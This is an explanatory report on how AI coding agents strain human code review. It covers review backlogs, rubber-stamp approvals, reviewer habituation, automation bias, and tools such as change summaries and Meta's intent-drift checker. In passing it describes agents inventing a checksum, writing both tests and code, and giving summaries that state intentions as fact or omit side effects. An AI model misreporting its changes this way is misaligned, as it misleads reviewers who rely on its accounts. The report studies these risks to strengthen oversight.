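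One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard economic formula, if AI and people start out contributing equally, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by about 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%, because human work is then almost the only limit on output.

### How a review queue grows

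Suppose 60 changes arrive each week and a team can review 50. The backlog grows by ten a week. After ten weeks, 100 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait two weeks for its turn. After 50 weeks, it will wait ten. If a changes arrive each week and the team reviews c of them, the wait after t weeks is:

wait = (a − c) × t / c

The wait for review keeps growing as long as changes arrive faster than a team can review them. For example, a team that receives 60 changes a week and spends 25 hours on review, at half an hour per change, can review only 50. It can stop the wait from growing by spending another five hours a week on review, cutting each review to 25 minutes, or getting authors to submit only 50 changes a week.

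Delays become serious even before arrivals exceed capacity, because changes arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest queue model, which treats the team as a single reviewer, a change takes an average of 1/(c − a) weeks from submission to the end of review, where c is the number of changes the team can review per week and a is the number that arrive. If a team can review 50 changes a week, the average is half a working day when 40 arrive, one day when 45 arrive, and a full week when 49 arrive. A 9% rise in volume, from 45 to 49, makes the delay five times as long. This may be one reason why approval times in Chen and Stratton's data grew faster than the number of changes.

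### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 changes made there between January 2024 and April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable because the company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

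The average active developer's monthly output more than doubled, from 21.2 submitted changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and adjusted for what coworkers were doing in the same month. By this method, AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and it is unclear from the data whether AI caused it.

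The company's total volume rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers would have had to read roughly three and a half times as fast to read everything in the same hours as before.

Instead, the company relied more on AI reviewers. The share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table applies He and colleagues' percentages to 100 changes before the growth and the corresponding 310 after it.

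| What people did with the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that received comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Most of the added volume went to silent approvals and to changes that nobody reviewed, which increased ninefold. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled while commented reviews per reviewer stayed flat, which is more likely to reflect hurried reading than careful reading that raised no comments.

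This did not show in the company's overall speed. He and colleagues measured how long merged changes took from the first saved edit, and tracked the threshold for the slowest tenth. Across all changes, that threshold rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes on which a person commented, it rose from about 63 hours before the growth to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through careful review.

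He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The paper acknowledges that these measures are coarse. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

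Woodruff argued that most teams respond to a large number of changes by rubber-stamping them, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's November version. Rubber-stamping can still happen, as it did at the company described by He et al. The company's target may have contributed, since it counted merged changes regardless of how well they were reviewed. One company isn't enough to establish that, and this one also introduced AI reviewers for everyone at about the same time.

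### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed and surveyed code reviewers. Most of the 24 interviewees worked in two very large repositories, where the researchers approached the people who had commented on the most changes. They emailed the survey to 28,130 developers, chosen at random from those who had recently commented on a change, and about 9% answered. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, roughly two to three times the average at Google in 2016. Of the respondents, 62% said keeping up with reviews had been difficult in the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed.

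| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

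Some interviewees felt pressure to hurry because they didn't want to hold up colleagues, and others because authors were chasing them for approval. One said that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes, and that reviewing is "not factored into anything". The laboratory evidence suggests that reviewers who feel rushed will miss more faults, but the survey measured how thorough people felt, not how many faults they found.

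Better descriptions are the clearest improvement. Newman and colleagues also list untested changes among the problems that AI has made less severe, but the survey answers don't support this, since as many respondents saw the problem more often as saw it less often.

Of the respondents, 56% also said review drained them more than it used to, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Roughly a fifth to a quarter disagreed with each statement. One interviewee, whose managers wanted people to stay in full control of the code, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

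The burden of review probably falls unevenly. Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that code authors ignored their comments, but survey respondents, on balance, said both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees' heavier review load may partly explain the difference. If so, an average can hide that the few people who review the most are struggling.

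These answers depend on people's memory of how review worked before AI, and the most overloaded developers may have been the most eager to respond or the least able to make time. Still, the larger changes match what He and colleagues found in company records.

### Whether using AI for review lightens the load

Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviewing better (78%) and faster (68%), while 4% said the quality had got worse and 11% said they were slower.

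Newman and colleagues looked at whether respondents had used AI for review, whether they had seen AI comments on the changes they reviewed, and how often each happened. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI arrived. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

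People with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review, so this finding doesn't show that it is useless. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill eight hours a day. Suppose that developer reviews 40 changes a week, and AI cuts each review from 30 minutes to 20. The AI saves almost seven hours a week, but the reviews still take more than 13. A colleague who reviews ten changes without AI spends only five hours, so in a survey the AI user would still appear to have the harder time.

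The correlation could also mean that AI comments create work, as 28% of respondents said that AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Another possibility is that reviewers save time on each change but then receive more changes. To separate these explanations, a company would have to give AI review tools to randomly chosen reviewers and compare their queues with everyone else's. The survey does suggest that widespread AI review is not enough to solve the problem, since 82% of respondents at this company had already used it and most still found it hard to keep up.

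### Reducing the load

Developers' highest-rated remedy was for authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. The author reads the finished change as a reviewer would, runs an AI reviewer on it and fixes any problems before submitting it. In the survey, 69% had used AI to review a change before submitting it or seen others do so, and this practice ranked first among 14 ways of using AI review well. One engineering manager asks the team to run its review agent before submitting, then asks the AI the same question afterwards to check whether they did.

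Authors can shorten the review queue by checking their changes before review, even if the number of changes stays the same. Suppose 40 changes arrive each week and half of them need a second review. That makes 60 reviews, but the team has time for only 50. If authors' checks reduce the share that need a second review to one in ten, the total falls to 44.

Authors can find many of the faults in their own code if they read it slowly, as Kemerer and Paulk's developers did, but those developers had written their programs by hand. An author who has only skimmed an agent's output understands the code less well, and one who described the task wrongly to the agent may well repeat the misunderstanding when checking the result. Newman and colleagues recommend self-review but warn that authors and reviewers see a change differently, so reviewers may still need to look for low-level problems.

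Readiness rules are a milder version of the same idea. An author can't request a review until the code builds, the tests pass and no further edits are planned. Of the respondents, 41% had used or seen such a rule, and 15% put it among the two most helpful measures. These rules stop reviewers from reading code that the author is about to replace. But if a team measures review time from the request, holding a change back for two days can make review look faster without getting the change to customers any sooner.

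Assigning more people or hours to review directly adds capacity. In the survey, 31% of respondents had used this measure or seen their organisation use it, and 11% rated it among the most helpful. Another 16% chose encouragement or rewards from management for doing reviews. Newman and colleagues suggest that companies could also cite review work in performance evaluations.

Woodruff argues that companies can't simply hire more reviewers, because in Chen and Stratton's data 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. New reviewers therefore need time to learn the code, but perhaps not much. At Microsoft, the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful roughly doubled by their third time reviewing the same part of the code. A company that wants more reviewers next year could start giving future reviewers easy changes to review now.

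All of these ratings come from people who had used a practice or seen it used, and Newman and colleagues stress that reports of helpfulness do not show that a practice is effective. A reviewer may like readiness rules because they mean fewer interruptions, even if just as many faults get through review. The closest thing to a test of effectiveness is Meta's randomised trial of an extra reviewer on risky changes, but it did not count faults.

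A proper trial would introduce a remedy to randomly chosen teams first and to the others later. It would have to measure what share of planted faults reviewers find as well as how long changes wait, because a team can cut its waiting time just by approving more changes automatically. Companies will be tempted to do that to raise output. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and 341.4% if it speeds up as quickly as coding.

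## Whether reviewers stay watchful when a machine wrote the code

Most measurements of how many faults reviewers find come from code that people wrote. Reviewers could miss more faults in code written by agents, either because those faults are harder to see or because reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong stop looking closely. On GitHub in 2025, reviewers approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience with the agents, but nobody has yet shown whether those reviewers became careless or the agents got better.

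### Faults in code that looks right

A programmer who doesn't understand a system usually can't change it successfully, so writing code by hand tests the author's understanding. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that approving an agent's change involves no such test. If the change has passed its automated checks, a reviewer can accept it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers, and suggests that the same could happen with code.

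Spinellis also argues that faults in AI-written code are unusually hard to spot. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as forgetting a step or misreading a specification, and a colleague who thinks differently may notice. A language model produces the most probable next piece of text, so its code tends to look correct even when it is wrong. Spinellis offers no data for this, and human faults can be just as hard to spot, such as the missing equals sign in the subscription example.

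Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched GitHub for commits (saved sets of edits) whose messages attributed a problem to an AI tool, and confirmed 230 of them. In one, GitHub's assistant Copilot had called a function named "selectRelevantChunks" where the program needed "selectChunks". The developer who repaired it also blamed "my poor review skills". In another, Copilot updated a security library and invented the checksum that the program used to verify the download, an error nobody could detect just by reading the checksum.

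The researchers also examined 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT made a coding mistake. An unsuitable overall approach accounted for about 12% of the mistakes in conversations but only 3% of those in commits, probably because developers rarely save code whose logic is visibly wrong. Overlooked corner cases made up about 6% of both. The mistakes that reach a reviewer may therefore be the less obvious ones. But the collection includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and blamed on AI, and it has no human-written code for comparison.

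In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) ran static analysis on more than 500,000 Python and Java functions written by people, and on versions that three language models wrote from the same descriptions. In Java, the human code drew more warnings about complicated logic, while the models' code often had unused inputs and leftover debugging output. The models' functions were shorter on average, but the tools flagged a security weakness in 6% to 20% of their Java functions and 3% of the human ones. A reviewer who skims code because it looks simple could miss such weaknesses. However, a warning is not a confirmed fault, and all three models, one of which was GPT-3.5, are now out of date.

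*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used static analysis to check agents' bug fixes that projects had already merged. Nearly half of the likely bugs it found were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which a tool can catch more reliably than a reader can.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 19% said they would block a human-written change and 44% said they would block an AI-written one.

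Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to observe how participants reviewed human-written code that was presented as partly AI-written. A label on some passages gave the name of an AI tool and the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from the code's.

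Participants looked longer at code with the label, by about 5 seconds on a 6-line passage that usually took 15, and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped about the same distance across the code with or without the label. Shorter jumps would have suggested more line-by-line reading and less skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that people spent more time without being more thorough.

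That conclusion is stronger than the measurement allows. The length of a jump shows how someone scans a page, not how well they understand it, and a reviewer who stares at a condition for five more seconds may be working out what it does. Some participants also kept checking the code against the prompt. The researchers did not score whether participants detected faults, so the extra time may or may not have helped them find more.

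Twelve participants said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and focused on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. If reviewers come to trust agents more with experience, they may therefore check the logic less.

In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, reported in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) had ten students review six fixes to a Java charting library. Each student saw three fixes labelled as the work of an automated repair tool and three labelled as a person's. They spent more time on the tests when the label named the tool, and more on the code when it named a person. They correctly judged 65% of the machine-labelled fixes and 60% of the others, in almost the same time, but ten students are too few to reveal a modest difference in accuracy. Relying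 on the tests is riskier with a coding agent, because the agent often writes both the tests and the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* describes a much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

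None of these experiments suggests that an AI label alone makes reviewers careless. But they tested people's first reactions, and it takes longer for people to habituate, or respond less to something the more often they see it.

### Approval rises with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. Their 11,429 reviews span about seven months of 2025. The researchers ordered the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done, then divided them into tenths.

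| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the remaining reviews left comments without a verdict.

Comparing each reviewer's earlier and later reviews shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This figure is safer because the people who reviewed most may account for much of the last tenth. About half of reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

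Approval rates rose only for agents' changes. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes in 31% of reviews and human-written changes in the same projects in 38%. By June, the figure for human-written changes had fallen to 29%, and the figure for agents' changes was about ten points higher.

The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so it doesn't mean reviewers read more slowly.

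### Better agents or less careful reviewers

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, but they had no measure of how good the agents' code was. The main agents all received updates during 2025. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

The researchers' main argument concerns the comments. They reason that people who had good grounds for trusting agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, whereas these reviewers also commented less. But a reviewer who reads a better change just as closely has less to comment on. The two explanations can leave the same record, as in this invented example:

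| Out of 100 changes | Early | Later, if agents improved | Later, if reviewers got careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty when submitted | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Sent back | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty when merged | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Reviewers send back half as many changes as before whether the agents improved or the reviewers got careless. Faulty merges fall by half in the first case and rise by half in the second.

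Yu and colleagues also found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. Better agents don't seem to explain this, since an update improves everyone's changes at once. But the reviewer can be the person who gave the agent its task, which Agarwal and colleagues call author-only review. Such a reviewer may learn to describe tasks better, so the agent's changes would improve with the reviewer's experience even if the model stayed the same. Teams may also have given agents more of the easy work, which would raise approval of agents' changes and lower it for the harder work that people kept.

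Faults found after merging provide some evidence. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written changes with as many human-written ones from popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The agents' changes introduced faults about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. So reviewers don't seem to have let through unusually faulty code. But agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, which should cause fewer faults anyway, and the comparison can't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of faults.

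To tell whether agents improved or reviewers became careless, researchers need to know what was wrong with the changes before anyone reviewed them. Engineers could re-examine a random sample of early and late submissions without knowing which were which. The late submissions would contain fewer faults if agents had improved, and the original reviews would have caught a smaller share of those faults if reviewers had become careless. Researchers could also plant faults that are equally hard to find early and late in each reviewer's experience.

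### Changes that people don't comment on

Yu and colleagues studied only changes that somebody reviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also included unreviewed changes. Of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular GitHub projects, 61% had no recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed 23%, and a person took part in reviewing 16%. They counted a change as unreviewed if someone approved it without comment, so people may have read some of the 61%.

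They also compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects. The last two rows below show their comment counts divided by the number of changes.

| Per 100 changes | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a recorded review | 71 | 65 |
| Changes on which a person commented | 30 | 31 |
| People's review comments | 43 | 74 |
| People's commands to AI tools | 17 | 1 |

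People took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as people's changes, but wrote fewer review comments on the agents' changes. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers classified comments. They counted "Please fix the time zone" as a review comment but "@copilot fix the time zone" as a command, although both point out the same fault. Even with commands included, agents' work received 60 comments per 100 changes, compared with 75 for people's work. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

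*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code needed more correction.

### When faults become rare

Better agents could make reviewers worse at finding the faults that remain, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it happens partly because people give up searching sooner. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

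A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more faults escape. At those rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 tools out of 500 in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second. For code:

escaped faults = faults submitted × share that reviewers miss

If agents halve the number of faults, more will get past review only if reviewers miss more than twice the share they missed before, which is impossible if they already missed half. But an hour of review would catch fewer faults, because there are fewer to find and reviewers miss a larger share of them. That strengthens Monperrus's economic argument against reviewing routine changes. A team could also mistake a long run of reviews that find nothing for proof that the code has no faults.

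Code review differs from searching an image in ways that could weaken the effect. A person searching an image for a tool decides within seconds, while a reviewer may spend many minutes on a change. Reviewers also often find something, usually a maintainability problem, which accounts for about three-quarters of their findings. That may keep them reading, though finding an unclear name does little to encourage them to look for faulty logic. Other differences could make the effect worse. A person looking for a tool knows roughly what it looks like, but many faults in code have no distinctive appearance, and reviewers may never learn what they missed. No experiment seems to have varied the share of changes that contain faults and measured how many of those faults reviewers find.

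If the effect does apply to code, it partly favours review by exception. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 changes (2%) were harmful. The risk score flagged 100 changes, of which 12 were harmful, so people who read only those would meet harmful changes six times as often as people who read all 1,000. But only 8 of the 900 unflagged changes (less than 1%) were harmful, so people who audit that group would probably miss the largest share of the harmful changes they read.

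### Keeping reviewers alert

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers both how their approval rate has changed and what faults were found later, but they tested none of these measures.

Rotating reviewers would stop one person from reading hundreds of changes by agents in a row, but it would send some changes to people who know the code less well and so give less useful comments. A team could avoid most of this problem by rotating work among people who already know the code. Moving reviewers from one agent to another may not help. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of three agents, though the samples were small.

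Long runs of approvals are easy to find but hard to interpret. If 95% of changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 changes in a row. A run that long is a reason for someone else to reread a few of the changes, but not evidence that the reviewer was careless.

Planting faults tests vigilance more directly. Airport screening systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener that the picture was a test. Screeners see more targets and get immediate feedback, and managers learn what share of the targets screeners catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar method for checking agents' output. In code review, a tool could insert a fault into a copy of a change, record whether the reviewer noticed, and restore the original before merging. If 2% of a team's changes are harmful and the tool plants faults in another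 5%, reviewers will see a faulty change 7% of the time.

The extra faults may not need to be spread evenly. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep detecting targets when the targets became rare again. A team could try a short session of planted faults before a long queue of agents' changes.

The planted faults should resemble the ones that agents produce. If a tool only swaps comparison operators, reviewers may learn to check only those. Faults that agents made and reviewers missed, such as the invented checksum, would be a better test.

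Researchers have often planted faults in code to measure how well reviewers find them, but no published trial seems to have used planted faults to keep reviewers alert on the job. A trial would need many faults. A reviewer who finds 5 of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 19% to 81%. If a team finds 100 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 43% to 57%, so planted faults work better for tracking a team than for judging one person.

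## Whether summaries and flagged comments help reviewers or narrow their search

Reviewers usually find the problems that a tool points out, but they may overlook the ones it doesn't mention. Researchers have measured this with simulated flights and mammograms, but there is less evidence from code review, and it is mixed. In one experiment, AI comments did not help developers find a larger share of planted problems. In another, a single comment about an unusual kind of fault made reviewers about five times as likely to spot a similar fault.

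### Missed warnings and wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others.

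Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice on an average of 3.92 of six occasions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. All but one followed wrong advice at least once. On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

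The aid helped overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was silent or wrong. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. People would probably rely less on a worse aid, so the real threshold may be higher.

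Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had studied separately, and explained both as results of where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the contradicting evidence, may have seen it and discounted it, or may have looked without taking it in. Displaying the code next to its summary helps only the people who wouldn't otherwise have looked at it.

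### Cancers that the computer didn't mark

Reading mammograms is closer to code review, because the reader searches a complicated picture for something that may not be there. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 professional readers the films of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They chose cases in which the software had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers, either marking nothing on the films or marking only the wrong places. Another 19 readers examined the same films without the software.

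The table shows how often readers correctly called women back for more tests. It leaves out six cancers that were probably invisible on the films.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 visible cancers | 61% | 73% |
| Cancers on films with no marks | 33% | 54% |
| Cancers on films marked only in the wrong places | 55% | 67% |

The software averaged about two marks per case, many of them false alarms, so a film with no marks looked unusually safe. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching such films early. Others may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. An AI reviewer that comments on nearly every code change could likewise make the few changes without comments look clean.

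The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the group without software only after seeing the poor results of the group that used it. The group without software also did slightly better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly. This difference could be chance, but it may mean that the group had better readers. Their qualifications don't suggest so, since only six of the 19 were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 who used the software.

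An average can hide this kind of harm. In an earlier trial of the same software, with 50 readers and 180 cases, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers readers caught. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, too few to show clearly what happens when it fails. Readers may not notice the harm either. Of ten readers who used the software in the later study and filled in a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial.

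### Developers with GPT-4's comments

Tufano and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in code review. They planted 48 problems, mostly about maintainability, in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In one, they had no AI comments. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, delete or add to. In the third, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had written and presented as AI output.

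| | No AI comments | GPT-4's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines with comments, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's comments had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, their final reviews would have included about 71%. Either the developers searched less once they had the comments, or GPT-4 mostly identified problems that they would have found anyway.

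The lines they commented on support the first explanation. Developers without AI comments each looked in different places, while those with a list tended to stay near the lines it mentioned. But the complete list doesn't seem to have narrowed their search by much. The programs had an average of four planted problems each. Developers without help found about two of these, so roughly 5.7 of the problems they reported were other ones. Developers with the complete list reported 5.6 problems that weren't on it.

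The experiment was also too small to show whether AI comments help. Given the uncertainty in its statistical model, GPT-4's comments could have raised the share of planted problems that reviewers found from 50% to about 66%, or cut it to about 33%.

The extra problems in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two experienced developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average and the additional ones from GPT-4 1.6. GPT-4 did not mention that one program converted numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16). Elsewhere, it described some self-explanatory code as sound and suggested adding comments.

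GPT-4 is out of date, and a current model would probably identify more of the planted problems, so the results with the complete list are a better guide to reviewing with today's tools. That list led developers to report nearly every planted problem. But even a perfect list saved them no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that the comments slowed developers down either.

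### When a comment works as a reminder

*Primers or Reminders* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether an existing comment distracts the next reviewer. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two Java changes. Each change contained two faults of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching faults. The researchers recorded who found the other two faults.

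In one change, the comment was about a function that would crash if another part of the program passed it null, an empty value. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume the other part has already checked for it. In the other change, the comment was about an overlooked corner case, which reviewers tend to look for anyway.

| Subject of the comment | Fault left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
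|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked null input | Another unchecked null input | 62% | 12% |
| Unchecked null input | Corner case | 67% | 82% |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 45% | 32% |
| Corner case | More familiar kind of null error | 59% | 64% |

Only the difference in the first row is too large to attribute to chance. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of faults they would otherwise forget, without distracting them from the rest. The evidence that comments remind reviewers is strong, but the evidence that they don't distract is weaker, because reviewers who saw a comment did somewhat worse on the fault of a different kind in both code changes. Across the two changes, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of the others. With so few reviewers, the true effect could range from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

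These results can be reconciled with those of Tufano and colleagues. A comment about null values gives reviewers something new to check in every function in the change. GPT-4's reviews each listed about nine problems tied to particular lines, which gave reviewers specific places to check and a lot to read. Braz and colleagues' instruction to look for security problems worked like the null comment, and it also raised detection several times over. An AI reviewer might therefore help more by naming a kind of fault that people forget to look for than by listing every line it would improve.

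### How a change summary can mislead

A reviewer who reads a summary before looking at any code may then expect the code to match it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar that gave a language model all the edits in a change and let it search the existing code and the ticket that had requested the work. The model then wrote a summary of the main changes and possible concerns. The researchers put every edit into the model's prompt because a model that searched for relevant passages might have missed some files.

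A coding agent can also describe its own change, based on the request and its plan. If the agent misunderstood the request, its description will probably contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

In the subscription example, an agent's summary might read: "Customers can now log in until the end of their last paid day." This could mislead the reviewer in several ways:

- It states what the agent meant the code to do. In Auckland, the code may still lock customers out at the wrong hour.
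- It may leave out a side effect. If the agent made the fix in a date function that the billing system also uses, the change could alter when customers are charged.
- It doesn't give the reason for the change. A reviewer who knew that the company had promised access until midnight local time would have cause to check the time zone.

A summary based only on the edits is less likely to present the agent's intentions as fact, but it can't include a reason that nobody wrote down.

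Ten reviewers at WirelessCar each tried the assistant on two real changes. For one change, it gave them its summary and concerns at the start. For the other, it only answered questions. Most preferred the summary first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code, while some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. But reviewers who don't know the code are also the least able to notice what a summary omits.

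One reviewer worried about focusing so much on the AI's suggestions that "maybe I could miss something else". Another guessed that such a tool might cut the problems a team misses from ten to two. The researchers didn't count the problems reviewers found, so the trial can't show which reviewer was right.

### Comparing the code with what the developer wanted

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ARCTIC system, which shows reviewers the developer's intent, how far the code departs from it, and the passages that most need a person's attention.

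Intent here means the reason for a change. A summary might report that the code now waits at most five seconds for an outside service, while the intent is to stop the program from freezing when that service doesn't respond. ARCTIC measures drift in three steps:

1. A model infers the intent from the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title and description, and any plans or linked tasks. It doesn't see the code.
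2. A model that sees the code, but not the conversation or description, lists what the edits do.
3. A model compares the two lists and gives a drift score from 0 to 100. It raises the score for requests that the code doesn't meet and for risky additions that nobody asked for.

Keeping the description out of the second step stops the model from repeating the agent's claims. But the comparison can only catch departures from expressed intent. If the developer never mentioned time zones, the faulty subscription fix could get a perfect score. The system also doesn't penalise additions it classifies as beneficial, although a reviewer might disagree or want to test them.

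ARCTIC rated 118 changes on a five-level scale of drift and matched human ratings 64% of the time. Most of its mistakes were off by one level. It did best at the extremes. People agreed with 20 of its 21 ratings of "perfect alignment", the lowest level. It did badly on moderate drift, identifying only seven of 20 cases.

The researchers chose those changes to cover every level of drift, so that sample doesn't show how common drift is. A separate sample of 247 pairs of successive versions of a change gives a rough estimate. In at least 193 pairs (78%), the earlier version scored above 25, the threshold for moderate drift. That figure probably overstates the problem in finished work, because it covers early versions that their authors later revised. It also compares code with inferred intent, so it doesn't measure how often agents' descriptions are false.

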